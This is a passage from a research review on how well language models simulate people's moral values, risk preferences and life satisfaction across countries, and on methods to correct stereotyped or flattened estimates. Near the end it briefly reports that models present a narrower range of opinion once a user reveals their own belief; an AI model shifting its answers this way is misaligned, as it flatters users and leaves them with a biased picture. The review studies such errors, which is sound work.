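| −0.6 | −0.2 | Right direction, but too small |
| −0.4 | 0 | No difference between the countries |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | Reversal |
| +0.2 | +0.6 | Exaggeration |

A model can overestimate Western countries and underestimate non-Western ones without ranking Westerners as more moral, if it fails to tell the countries apart. For example, if Nigerians rate themselves well above Americans, a model that gives the same estimate for both countries can produce this pattern. If that estimate is close to the real American average, the model will also be more accurate about Americans, as GPT-4o was about Western countries.

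Some of the underestimates could also come from how people use rating scales. If people in a country tend to agree with any statement, a model that doesn't account for this will underestimate all six values, even if it correctly identifies what people there care about. But this tendency can't explain why the models overestimated Care and Authority in Western countries while underestimating Equality and Purity in most countries, because it would push all the errors in the same direction.

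### The researchers' checks

English prompts can't fully explain the models' poor performance. To test that explanation, Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages, according to PsyPost. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

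The researchers repeated the comparison with a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which describes morality as seven ways of cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western populations, so the choice of six values in the first questionnaire is unlikely to have caused the pattern. The result is weaker evidence against the rating-scale explanation, since people who agree with most statements on one questionnaire will probably do so on another.

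The researchers also ran similar tests with Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. Atari told PsyPost that different systems, including Llama and OpenAI's ChatGPT, can produce such distortions.

The human data are less reliable for some countries than for others. Zewail and colleagues recruited their main sample online, so it may overrepresent educated people with international connections, especially in countries where fewer people use the internet. Weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for this. The models' estimates for Nigeria as a whole are even further off than they seem if educated Nigerians care less about Purity than other Nigerians do, and closer if they care more.

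All the OpenAI models in the study are now several generations old. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to rerun the study to find out.

### Do people make the same mistake?

Atari told PsyPost that AI systems can misjudge groups in much the same ways people do. He and his colleagues had in mind "valence inaccuracy", the tendency to overestimate the good qualities of groups similar to one's own and underestimate those of other groups. They reasoned that a model trained mostly on Western text might treat Western countries as similar and other countries as foreign.

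Without people's predictions about the same countries and the same 36 statements, researchers can't show that models and people share this error and can only draw an analogy. The paper's abstract, the university's announcement and PsyPost's report describe only people's ratings of themselves and the models' estimates. None mentions asking Americans, for instance, how the average Egyptian would answer.

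The analogy may not hold for every value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Egyptians give Purity an average rating of 4.2 and a model estimates 3.7. If Americans guess 3.8, they make nearly the same error as the model. But many Americans probably think of Egypt as religious and traditional, and might guess 4.6. They would then overestimate the rating, while the model underestimates it. Similarly, when Graham, Nosek and Haidt asked Americans to predict the moral values of liberals and conservatives, people expected conservatives to care more about purity than they actually did.

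The human pattern also depends on who is making the judgement. If people favour groups similar to their own, Egyptians and Americans should each overestimate the moral concern of their compatriots. A model that always favours Western countries could match the Americans' predictions but not the Egyptians'. But people don't always favour their own country. Hugh-Jones found that participants expected slightly more dishonest reports of coin flips from their compatriots than from foreigners.

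A fair test would be easy to set up because the questionnaire and the self-ratings already exist. Researchers could give people in several countries the same prompt they gave the models, then compare the people's estimates for each value with the models' estimates. If the models' errors matched those of Americans but not those of Egyptians, that would be much better evidence that the models had learned a Western view of other countries.

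UMass Amherst quotes Zewail as saying that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. The study supports this advice only indirectly, because it used the average-person prompt, whereas a silicon sample normally consists of answers to persona prompts. Zhao and colleagues found with inkblots that such answers can be far less stereotyped than a model's predictions about a group. Models might likewise be more accurate, or wrong in a different way, if they rated the moral statements in the role of individual Egyptians.

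### Smaller differences between cultures

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) also reports that models tend to understate moral differences between cultures and that their answers agree poorly with survey results.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) had one multilingual model make moral and civic judgements in several languages, and compared its answers with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The answers varied with the language, but didn't preserve the moral differences between countries. The answers agreed best with the surveys in WEIRD countries. One limitation is that a language doesn't identify a single country, so a prompt in Spanish doesn't indicate whether the model should answer like someone in Spain or Mexico.

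People can also express moral values without rating anything. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) studies the morals that people and models draw from stories. One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper might conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that people who have plenty should share.

One study machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task in the role of a native speaker from the relevant country.

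The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote were similar in meaning to those people wrote, and human judges preferred them. But the models' morals drew on a narrower set of values and varied much less between languages. For the Egyptian novel, GPT-4o wrote in Arabic that the pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage, and in Czech that the search for truth and personal freedom may require courage.

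The human morals hardly differed by culture, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the models missed large cultural differences. Two morals for the same story in different languages had an average similarity in meaning of 0.42. Two in the same language scored only 0.011 higher, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). Most of the variation among the human morals therefore seems to have come from differences between individuals, which may be much of what the models lacked.

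Wu and Piper also removed about 12% of the human morals because they were so similar to the models' that participants might have used AI to write them. Removing them could have made people look more different from the models than they are, but the results held when Wu and Piper put these morals back.

### How well models predict answers to dilemmas

The studies so far are about ratings and opinions, but people who endorse the same values can make different choices in a dilemma. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, including a set of trolley problems and the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one of the trolley problems, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a man can divert it onto a track where it will kill one.

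For chatbots, the prompt described a group and asked what percentage of it would choose each option. To score the estimate, Hu and colleagues compared it with a guess that gives every option the same share:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from the real answers to the model's estimate}}{\text{distance from the real answers to an even guess}}\right)$$

The distance is the share of people who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. Suppose 80% of people would divert the boxcar and a model estimates 65%. The model is off by 15 points and a guess of 50% would be off by 30, so the model scores 50. A perfect estimate would score 100. An estimate of 20% would be off by 60 points and score −100.

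This formula divides by zero when people are evenly split, because the even guess is then exactly right. For the actual scores, Hu and colleagues therefore divided by the even guess's average distance over the whole collection.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a score of 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, and ten of the 45 models did worse than an even guess. On average, 19% of people would have to change their answers to match Claude's estimates, compared with 35% for an even guess.

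The models scored higher on opinion surveys than on choices between gambles or moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence of a gap between the values that models express and the actions they predict. But the score also depends on how divided people are, so a low score on dilemmas doesn't have to mean that a model's errors are large. If 55% of people choose one option, a guess of 50% is off by only 5 points and is very hard to beat. In a regression that controlled for the model and for how divided people were, the models' estimates were about 4 points closer to people's answers on the Moral Machine dilemmas than on Afrobarometer, a survey of public opinion in Africa.

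### A good score can hide a missing national gap

SimBench covers people from more than 130 countries, but Hu and colleagues pooled all the participants for the moral dilemmas instead of testing by country. In the trolley problems, for instance, the prompt described the group only as users of the Moral Machine website. They tested specific groups only on five large opinion surveys. Researchers could test the trolley problems by country, since the data include where each of the 19,720 participants lived.

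Even in a test by country, a good average score wouldn't show that a model can predict how countries differ. Suppose 75% of people in one country would spare the young and 60% in another, and a model estimates 68% for both, which is off by 7 and 8 points. A guess of 50% for both would be off by 25 and 10 points, or 17.5 on average. Measured against that average, the model scores 60 and 54. Those scores are far better than Claude's overall score, even though the model's estimates miss the 15-point gap between the countries. Researchers would need to report the difference between the model's estimates for the two countries as well as its score.

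The results for specific groups suggest that such a test would be hard for models. All five models that Hu and colleagues compared did worse at estimating a specific group's answers than at estimating everyone's. Scores dropped by 9.9 points on average for groups defined by how religious they are, but only by 1.2 points for men and women. These figures probably overstate the usual difficulty, because Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ most. Still, religion is closely tied to many moral disagreements between countries.

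Training a model to be a helpful chatbot can also distort its estimates. Compared with the same models before this training, chatbots were up to 40 points better on questions where people largely agreed, but worse where people were most divided. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8, equivalent to a 76–24 split between two options. If 90% of people in one country would divert the boxcar and 60% in another, the training might improve the estimate for the first country and worsen it for the second.

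Larger models did better within most families. Llama 3.1 scored about 0 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 17 with 70 billion and 28 with 405 billion. This suggests that newer models will score better, but not that they will stereotype less, since Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the larger model in each family had a higher stereotyping index. Reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5, and GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1.

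### Trolley problems in different languages

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used answers from students who spoke Persian as their first language and English as their second. In a trolley problem with three options, 26.9% chose to push a man in front of the trolley, 34% to flip a switch and 39.2% to do nothing. Those who answered in English more often chose to sacrifice one person to save more, while those who answered in Persian preferred to do nothing.

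ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch, as did about a third of the students, though another answer was more common among them. A single answer from each model can't usefully be compared with the distribution of students' answers, because a model that can describe the distribution accurately may still give the same answer every time. To study the effect of language, a researcher would have to ask the model in both Persian and English what percentage of people would choose each answer, and check whether its estimates shift as people's answers do.

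The models' choice also seems to conflict with research described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In that research, models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". The form of the question may explain the difference. A model that tends to answer "no" will seem to favour inaction when asked whether to flip the switch, and action when asked whether to leave it alone. The students' version had no yes-or-no question, and flipping the switch was the less violent of two ways to act.

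If this tendency is stronger in one language than in another, it could produce a gap between countries that is unrelated to morality. A researcher can check for this by asking each question in both forms in every language.

### Which Moral Machine preferences are stable?

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares many versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and other models with people on all nine features of the Moral Machine dilemmas. It mainly uses people's overall preferences for comparison, rather than those of particular countries. Before interpreting a model's preferences as its view of what people in a country prefer, researchers need to know whether those preferences change with the wording.

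Oh and Demberg tested whether several models gave the same answer when a prompt changed in trivial ways, such as new labels, an added separator or a question mark at the end of the instruction. The most stable model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a prompt in only 12.6% of dilemmas.

Some preferences were much more stable than others. Oh and Demberg used about 1,000 dilemmas per feature, in which the two sides differed only in that feature. For each dilemma, they compared the model's answers to the original prompt, a changed prompt, and the changed prompt with (A) and (B) as labels. The table shows how often the three answers were not all the same, averaged over seven changes. A model that answered at random would be inconsistent in 75% of dilemmas.

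| The two sides differ in | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|
| Species (people or pets) | 16% |
| Number of people | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Age | 59% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

Llama fairly reliably chose to save people over pets and more people over fewer, but its answers about age were much closer to random. This makes it hard to compare countries, because age is one of the features on which Awad and colleagues found clear differences between groups of countries. If a simulated Japanese person spared the old more often than a simulated American did, a researcher using a model like this one would have to repeat the comparison with other labels and wordings before attributing the difference to nationality.

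## Why the errors arise and what reduces them

Some of a model's errors come from labels or wording, and a researcher can remove them by changing the prompt. Researchers trace the errors that persist whatever the wording to the text that models learn from, the way models generalise from it, and the training that follows.

### Text written by outsiders

Most writers don't mention which group they belong to. A student in Shanghai who posts about money rarely begins with "as a Chinese student", but an American journalist writing about Chinese students has to name them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that a model therefore connects a group's name mainly with text about the group, which is at least as likely to be written by outsiders as by members. A persona prompt contains the name, so it may lead the model to reproduce outsiders' views of the group.

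This would explain an odd detail of their experiment, in which simulated White people resembled outsiders' imitations when describing life in America. White Americans seldom mention their own race, while other people do. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results and didn't examine who had written the training text. A direct test would be to train two copies of a small model, one with outsiders' writing about a country and one without it.

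If the explanation is right, prompts should use cues that normally accompany a person's own writing. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", because an author's name often appears beside a text. The answers often moved closer to what Black men and women had written about themselves, but differences remained. Using names requires no survey data, but it only works for groups with recognisable names. Language is the obvious equivalent for nationality, but Song and colleagues found that prompts in Chinese made simulated gamblers in Hong Kong and Nanjing less accurate.

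A more thorough remedy is to put real people's answers into the prompt. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels and colleagues turned World Values Survey participants' answers about core values, such as religion and authority, into short descriptions. A model then answered other survey questions in the role of each person, and the researchers averaged the answers for each country. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten countries.

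For most combinations of model and country, prompts with these value personas gave more accurate averages than prompts with a country's name or a list of demographic traits. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana and smallest where ordinary prompts already did well, as in the United Kingdom. Adding nationality made a large difference to demographic personas but only a modest one to value personas. This suggests that a model with a value persona depends much less on what it has learned about the country's name, including any stereotype. Value personas come closer than any correction discussed below to removing a stereotype instead of shifting an average.

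The method requires a survey of values in the country, although surveying a fairly small number of people provides most of the benefit. The test also favoured the method, because the descriptions and the questions came from the same survey and overlapped in subject. For example, a person's attitude to religion helped to predict how important they would say religion was. The questions didn't include gambles, and someone's views on religion and authority may reveal little about whether they would bet on a coin flip.

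### Overweighting what makes a group distinctive

People can exaggerate a difference between groups even when their information is accurate. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) explains this with an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A trait is "representative" of a group if it is more common there than in a comparison group, even if it is rare in both. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are 65 or older, but that is a higher share than in the rest of the United States. Older residents therefore come to mind first, and people overestimate the average age in Florida.

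Let $p_t$ be the share of a group with trait $t$, and $q_t$ the share in the comparison group. In one version of the theory, the share that people imagine is

$$\tilde{p}_t = \frac{p_t\,(p_t/q_t)^{\theta}}{\sum_s p_s\,(p_s/q_s)^{\theta}},$$

where the sum covers all the possible traits and $\theta$ is the strength of the distortion. If $\theta$ is 0, people imagine the true shares.

Suppose again that 60% of students in Shanghai and 45% in Chicago take the coin flip, and let $\theta$ be 1. For Shanghai, the flip gets a weight of 0.60 × (0.60 / 0.45), or 0.80, and the sure sum gets 0.40 × (0.40 / 0.55), or 0.29. People will imagine that 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.29), or 73%, of students in Shanghai take the flip. The same calculation for Chicago gives 31%. The gap grows from 15 points to about 42, but people still correctly imagine that the flip is more common in Shanghai.

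With two options, the formula can't reverse a gap between two groups at any positive $\theta$, because it always widens the gap. Bordalo and colleagues prove the same for averages on a longer scale, as long as $p_t/q_t$ rises or falls steadily along it. So representativeness alone doesn't explain why Hsee and Weber's students thought Americans were bolder. Had the students started from accurate figures, the formula implies that they would have overestimated how bold Chinese students were. But if they started with the two cities' figures swapped, it would have made their mistake larger.

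There is an exception when the ratio doesn't change steadily, because a small, conspicuous minority can then reverse the gap. Suppose that on Hsee and Weber's scale from 1 to 8, 10% of students in one city score 1, 20% score 4 and 70% score 5, while in another city the shares are 1%, 69% and 30%. The first city gambles slightly more on average (4.40 against 4.27). But students who refuse every gamble are ten times as common there, and with $\theta$ at 1 the imagined averages become 3.49 and 4.05, so the first city seems to gamble less. Cowboys and start-up founders might have a similar effect on people's image of Americans, though that is speculation.

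Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, looked for this kind of exaggeration in models. They used the American National Election Studies, a survey in which people give their own position on topics such as health insurance and also say where they would place each party. Six models placed the parties on the same scales. The researchers then estimated $\gamma$ in

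$$\text{predicted}_R = \text{actual}_R + \gamma\,(\text{actual}_R - \text{actual}_D),$$

where $R$ stands for the average Republican position and $D$ for the average Democratic one. People's predictions had an average $\gamma$ of 0.44. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. If Republicans really averaged 5 and Democrats 4, people would place the Republicans at 5.44 and GPT-3.5 would place them at 6.66.

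This is some of the best evidence that models make the same kind of error as people, because it includes measured answers, people's predictions and models' predictions. On average, the models' errors were in the same direction as people's, and larger. But $\gamma$ varied widely between topics, and the models are old. The question was also about parties, while the measured answers came from voters. If politicians are further apart than their voters, some of what looks like exaggeration is accurate.

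People can sometimes correct this error when they know about it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried warning the models about it, asking them for reasons, or asking them to revise their answers after a warning. They scored how lopsided each model's most distinctive answer was. A plain warning reduced GPT-4's score on the political questions from 115 to 27, close to the 18 for real survey answers. But it raised Llama 3 8B's score from 11 to 17 and hardly changed Qwen 2.5 72B's.

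Warning the model requires no data and takes little effort, but a lower exaggeration score doesn't guarantee that the model places the parties correctly. A warning helps even less when the model has the gap reversed, because exaggerating less shrinks the gap without correcting its direction.

### Little text from poorer countries

Models may also know less about countries that produce less of the text on the internet. The largest test of this idea, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), used data from 1,000 World Values Survey participants in each of 64 countries. It gave four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) a long profile of each participant, including income, health, religion and country, and asked them to estimate the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

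The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regressions, which had the advantage of learning from the real answers of 80% of the participants. The models did much worse on differences between countries. After adjusting for people's traits, countries actually ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models mostly placed them within half a point of it. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are considerably more satisfied than their circumstances suggest, and the models missed this completely.

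The models' errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. A shortage of text from those countries would produce this pattern, but so could a difference in how satisfied people are. Both the models and the regressions were least accurate about people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. If such people are more common in poor countries, errors will be larger there even if the training text covers every country equally. This can't explain why the models flattened the differences between countries, but the flattening isn't clear evidence of missing text either, since there is plenty of writing from Mexico.

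Pataranutaporn and colleagues also suspected that models rely on associations between words. People often write about education as the way to a good life, and the models overestimated how much it adds to life satisfaction once income and health are taken into account. They underestimated the importance of feeling free to choose how to live.

The preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested this suspicion with traits that nobody has. The researchers gave the models fabricated research papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then asked the models about people with traits that the papers hadn't mentioned but whose wording fell between the two, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

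GPT, Gemma and Llama predicted gradually lower satisfaction as the wording moved from unicorn to dinosaur. The pattern reversed when the papers made the opposite claims, and papers about unrelated traits produced no pattern. Claude's predictions shifted only slightly, and the shift wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues shows that a model can extend a claim to anything with a similar description. A stereotype about China might spread in this way to countries that the model has read less about, such as Mongolia, but the experiment didn't test this. The results aren't enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the models follow similarities in language and don't understand the concepts, because no people took part for comparison, and a person who had read the same papers might also guess that a dragon has much the same effect as a dinosaur.

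### Adding facts to the prompt

If a model lacks information about a country, a researcher can supply it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied with their lives as comparable Americans, or more so, although the survey showed they were much less satisfied. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told it that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions, its estimates for all four countries fell below the American level. Its errors there shrank substantially, but the estimates were still too high.

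The sentence also changed Claude's predictions for Latin America and other regions it didn't mention. It shifted the average prediction but gave no information about which Ethiopians are satisfied. The researchers could write it only because a survey had already measured the difference, and the fabricated papers suggest that a false claim would have changed a model's predictions just as easily.

Adding descriptive facts about a country to the prompt may not reduce the errors at all. Powdthavee and Geiger tested this in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), the published version of their study of 125 countries. When the prompt gave only a country's name, Claude's predictions of people's guesses about their compatriots had a correlation of −0.11 with the real guesses across countries. Adding facts about age, education, religion, income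 and climate left the correlations close to zero for all four models. Claude's correlation rose to 0.52 only when the prompt included the measured share of people willing to pay.

The published version also makes Claude's small average error look less impressive. With all the information, Claude was off by an average of 5.1 percentage points, but predicting 41.31% for every country would have been off by only 5.4. When Claude had to use its own estimate of the share of willing people, its predictions were unrelated to the real guesses. So the only fact that helped was the actual share, which a researcher would normally need a survey to obtain.

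### Training after the text

The further training that turns a model into a chatbot, partly on people's ratings, could explain why simulated people are so alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the earlier stage, when a model learns from text, because it rewards the model for producing likely text. But the usual score at that stage, cross-entropy, rewards a model for matching the variety in the text. The penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that came next. Suppose 60% of texts continue with "the coin flip" and 40% with "the sure sum". A model that assigns 60% to the flip and 40% to the sure sum has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that assigns them 99% and 1% has an average penalty of 1.85.

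Training on ratings can reward a single preferred answer. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that chatbot training improved estimates where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided.

Direct evidence on culture is limited and mixed. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, in cases where a cultural norm conflicts with someone's own preference. The tuning made Llama much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral follow the norm more. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models fitted standard economic theories of risk better than models trained only on text or models trained on human feedback. Neither result is evidence that human feedback creates or strengthens stereotypes about nations.

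Newer models still give answers that vary too little. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries. Within income groups, the predictions varied less than people's real answers, by 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 59% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But the models preserved much of the pattern across groups. In the poorest group, people's answers varied 45% more than the average for all income groups, and Claude's predictions varied 58% more than its own average.

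We should expect some of this narrowing, because Powdthavee asked for a single best prediction per person. If a profile accounts for 30% of the variation in people's answers, even the best possible predictions from it would have a standard deviation only $\sqrt{0.30}$, or 55%, as large as that of the real answers. This doesn't explain any narrowing of the differences between countries, since the best possible predictions would still reproduce every country's average.

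### Restoring the spread

The simplest way to make answers more varied is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely answers more often. A temperature of $T$ changes the probability $p_k$ of answer $k$ to a value proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. On a rating scale, however, this tends to pull the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore use

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k},$$

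where $r_k$ is the number of the answer on the scale and $\beta$ takes whatever value keeps the average unchanged. The table shows an invented example with $T = 2$.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's original probabilities | 1% | 2% | 7% | 80% | 10% | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Higher temperature alone | 6% | 8% | 15% | 52% | 18% | 3.69 | 1.05 |
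| Abels and colleagues' correction | 3% | 5% | 12% | 55% | 26% | 3.96 | 0.90 |

Abels and colleagues chose $T$ for each question using people's answers to the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the real ones. But the method is designed to keep the average, so if a model's simulated Chinese people are too cautious on average, their corrected answers will vary realistically around the wrong average.

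### Fine-tuning on a small human sample

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specific examples. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports that prompts were ineffective at changing models' risk preferences, while fine-tuning reliably matched them to a chosen target. Fine-tuning can only help correct a model's predictions about differences between countries if the target is accurate.

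Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested how few people's answers are enough for fine-tuning. They used an experiment in which 929 American adults played attackers choosing between two targets. Participants estimated how likely it was that new security technology protected the first target, the second or both, then decided whether to attack and which target to choose. The data were unpublished, so GPT-4.1 couldn't have memorised them.

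Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 produced only 19 different combinations of estimates across 929 simulated people, compared with 340 among the real participants. It also nearly always attacked the target it had rated most likely to be protected. The researchers fine-tuned it on data from about 30 people in one of the experiment's eight groups. It then produced 244 or 374 combinations, depending on how they chose those people. The distance between the simulated and real distributions fell by at least half, and the simulated attackers chose the protected target much less often.

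Still, none of the fine-tuned models reproduced the effects that the original study had estimated with regressions. This seriously limits their use for comparing countries, because a gap between countries is also a regression effect, that of nationality. A fine-tuned model could produce a realistic mix of answers and still get the difference between the United States and China wrong. The models also remained most accurate for White participants, even when the researchers balanced the training sample by ethnicity. The study included only Americans, so it doesn't show whether data from 30 people from Shanghai would correct a stereotype about China.

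### Correcting a simulated sample with a human one

A researcher can also correct the model's results without changing the model. Suppose the model simulates 10,000 students in Shanghai answering the coin-flip question, and 42% take the flip. The researcher also asks 200 real students, and 60% take it. When the model simulates those same 200 students, 43% do. The model's estimate for this group is therefore 17 points too low, and adding 17 points to the large sample's 42% gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

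Hullman and colleagues describe a more flexible version called prediction-powered inference:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y}_{\text{real}} - \lambda\left(\bar{S}_{\text{same people}} - \bar{S}_{\text{large sample}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the real answers and $\bar{S}$ an average of simulated ones. In the example, the estimate is 60% minus $\lambda$ times one percentage point, which gives the 59% above if $\lambda$ is 1. If the model's answers are unrelated to the real ones, the best $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the 200 students. So using a bad model wastes effort but doesn't bias the result, as long as the real students come from the same population as the simulated ones and the model wasn't trained on the real students' answers.

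The gain in precision is usually small. If the simulated sample is very large, $n$ real people become worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people, where $\rho$ is the correlation between individuals' real and simulated answers. Suchecki and Florès found correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 for attitude questions. At 0.28, the 200 students would be worth about 217. Hullman and colleagues cite similar results from practice. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated moral decisions to 10,000 real ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 real ones, and in two social surveys the gain was no more than 14%.

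To correct a model's estimate of the gap between two countries, a researcher needs data from real people in both. If a model is 5 points too high for Americans and 5 points too low for Chinese people, its errors cancel out when averaged across the two groups, but its estimate of the gap is off by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues give a similar warning about accuracy in general, citing a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

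With a sample of people's answers from each country, the method can correct a reversed or exaggerated difference between countries even if nobody knows what caused the error. It corrects only the estimate, and the stereotype remains in the model, so a researcher who switches from questions about coin flips to questions about medical risks has to survey people again.

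## What shared stereotypes mean for pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is meant to help a model serve people with different values. A researcher can correct a single estimate about people in Shanghai with a survey, but the developer of an assistant used there can't run a survey for every question, so the assistant's answers depend on whatever the model has learned about them. If the model has learned the same mistaken stereotypes that its developers and users believe, pluralistic alignment can fail without anyone noticing.

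### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three things people may want from a pluralistic model. "Overton pluralism" means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. "Steerable pluralism" means faithfully reflecting a specified perspective, such as that of a culture or a philosophical school. "Distributional pluralism" means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.

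Suppose someone asks whether to put a bonus into savings or shares. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain the case for each. A steerable model told to answer as an investor in Shanghai would answer as such an investor might. If 60% of investors in Shanghai chose shares, a distributional model of that group would choose shares in 60% of its answers.

Researchers have since turned these definitions into training methods and tests. *Modular Pluralism*, an earlier system, used one model to merge the answers of models of separate communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

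Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and also considered whose preferences count, whether those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. Only 29 were specific enough to classify by both aim and group. Several of these tested whether models could be steered to a country's views or match its distribution of answers. The four on Overton pluralism each treated a population as a whole, without comparing countries or smaller groups.

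*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that disagreement should stay visible when a user pushes back. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover less of the range of opinion once a user reveals their own belief. So a user who says Chinese investors are cautious might hear less about those who aren't.

### How a stereotype defeats each aim

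In Hsee and Weber's experiments, Chinese students took more financial risks than American students did. Suppose an American fund manager tells an assistant to answer as a Chinese investor, and it picks savings, explaining that it would rather protect the family's money than chase a high return. The assistant has followed the instruction, and the manager, who also thinks of Chinese investors as cautious, sees nothing wrong, but the answer may reflect an outsider's stereotype.

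Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate a change in the answers from an improvement. Let $P_0$ be the model's answers without a persona, $P_g$ its answers in the role of group $g$, and $H_g$ the group's real answers. If $D$ is the distance between two sets of answers, the benefit of the persona is

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, H_g) - D(P_g, H_g).$$

Suppose 60% of real investors in Shanghai choose shares, and the model chooses them 50% of the time without a persona and 30% with one. The persona's benefit is the error without it minus the error with it, which is 10 − 30, or −20 points. The persona changed the model's answers a lot and made them worse.

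In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) found this problem with demographic groups rather than nations. They had 23 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. They ran each model with and without a demographic profile, and compared its ratings with those of 971 people. When they told instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person, the models' ratings were less similar to Black people's than with no profile.

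The table shows some of the gaps between groups on a scale from 0 to 1. Each simulated gap is the difference between the average shifts that two profiles caused in instruction-tuned models.

| | Real gap | Simulated gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White raters | +0.070 | +0.106 | Exaggeration |
| Politeness, Black minus White raters | +0.029 | −0.048 | Reversal |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 | Invented difference |
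| Politeness, Asian minus White raters | −0.026 | −0.022 | Almost none |

Occhipinti and colleagues count the Asian profile as a failure because it raised the politeness ratings, while Asian raters gave lower ratings than average. But the White profile raised them even more, so the gap between the two profiles is nearly right. The researchers attribute the errors to stereotypes, but they didn't ask people to predict how each group would rate the texts, so we don't know whether people have the same stereotypes.

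A stereotype can also narrow the range of views that an Overton-pluralistic model presents. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Applying the second criterion requires estimating how many people agree. A developer who wrongly thinks that hardly anyone in China favors risky investments might leave that view out of an overview of Chinese opinion, and the overview could still look balanced because it contains several other views.

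Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, avoided this problem by asking people about their own views. Each of 1,209 Americans gave their opinion on three of 60 questions and rated how well answers from eight models represented it. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. A model counted as covering a view if the people who held it rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

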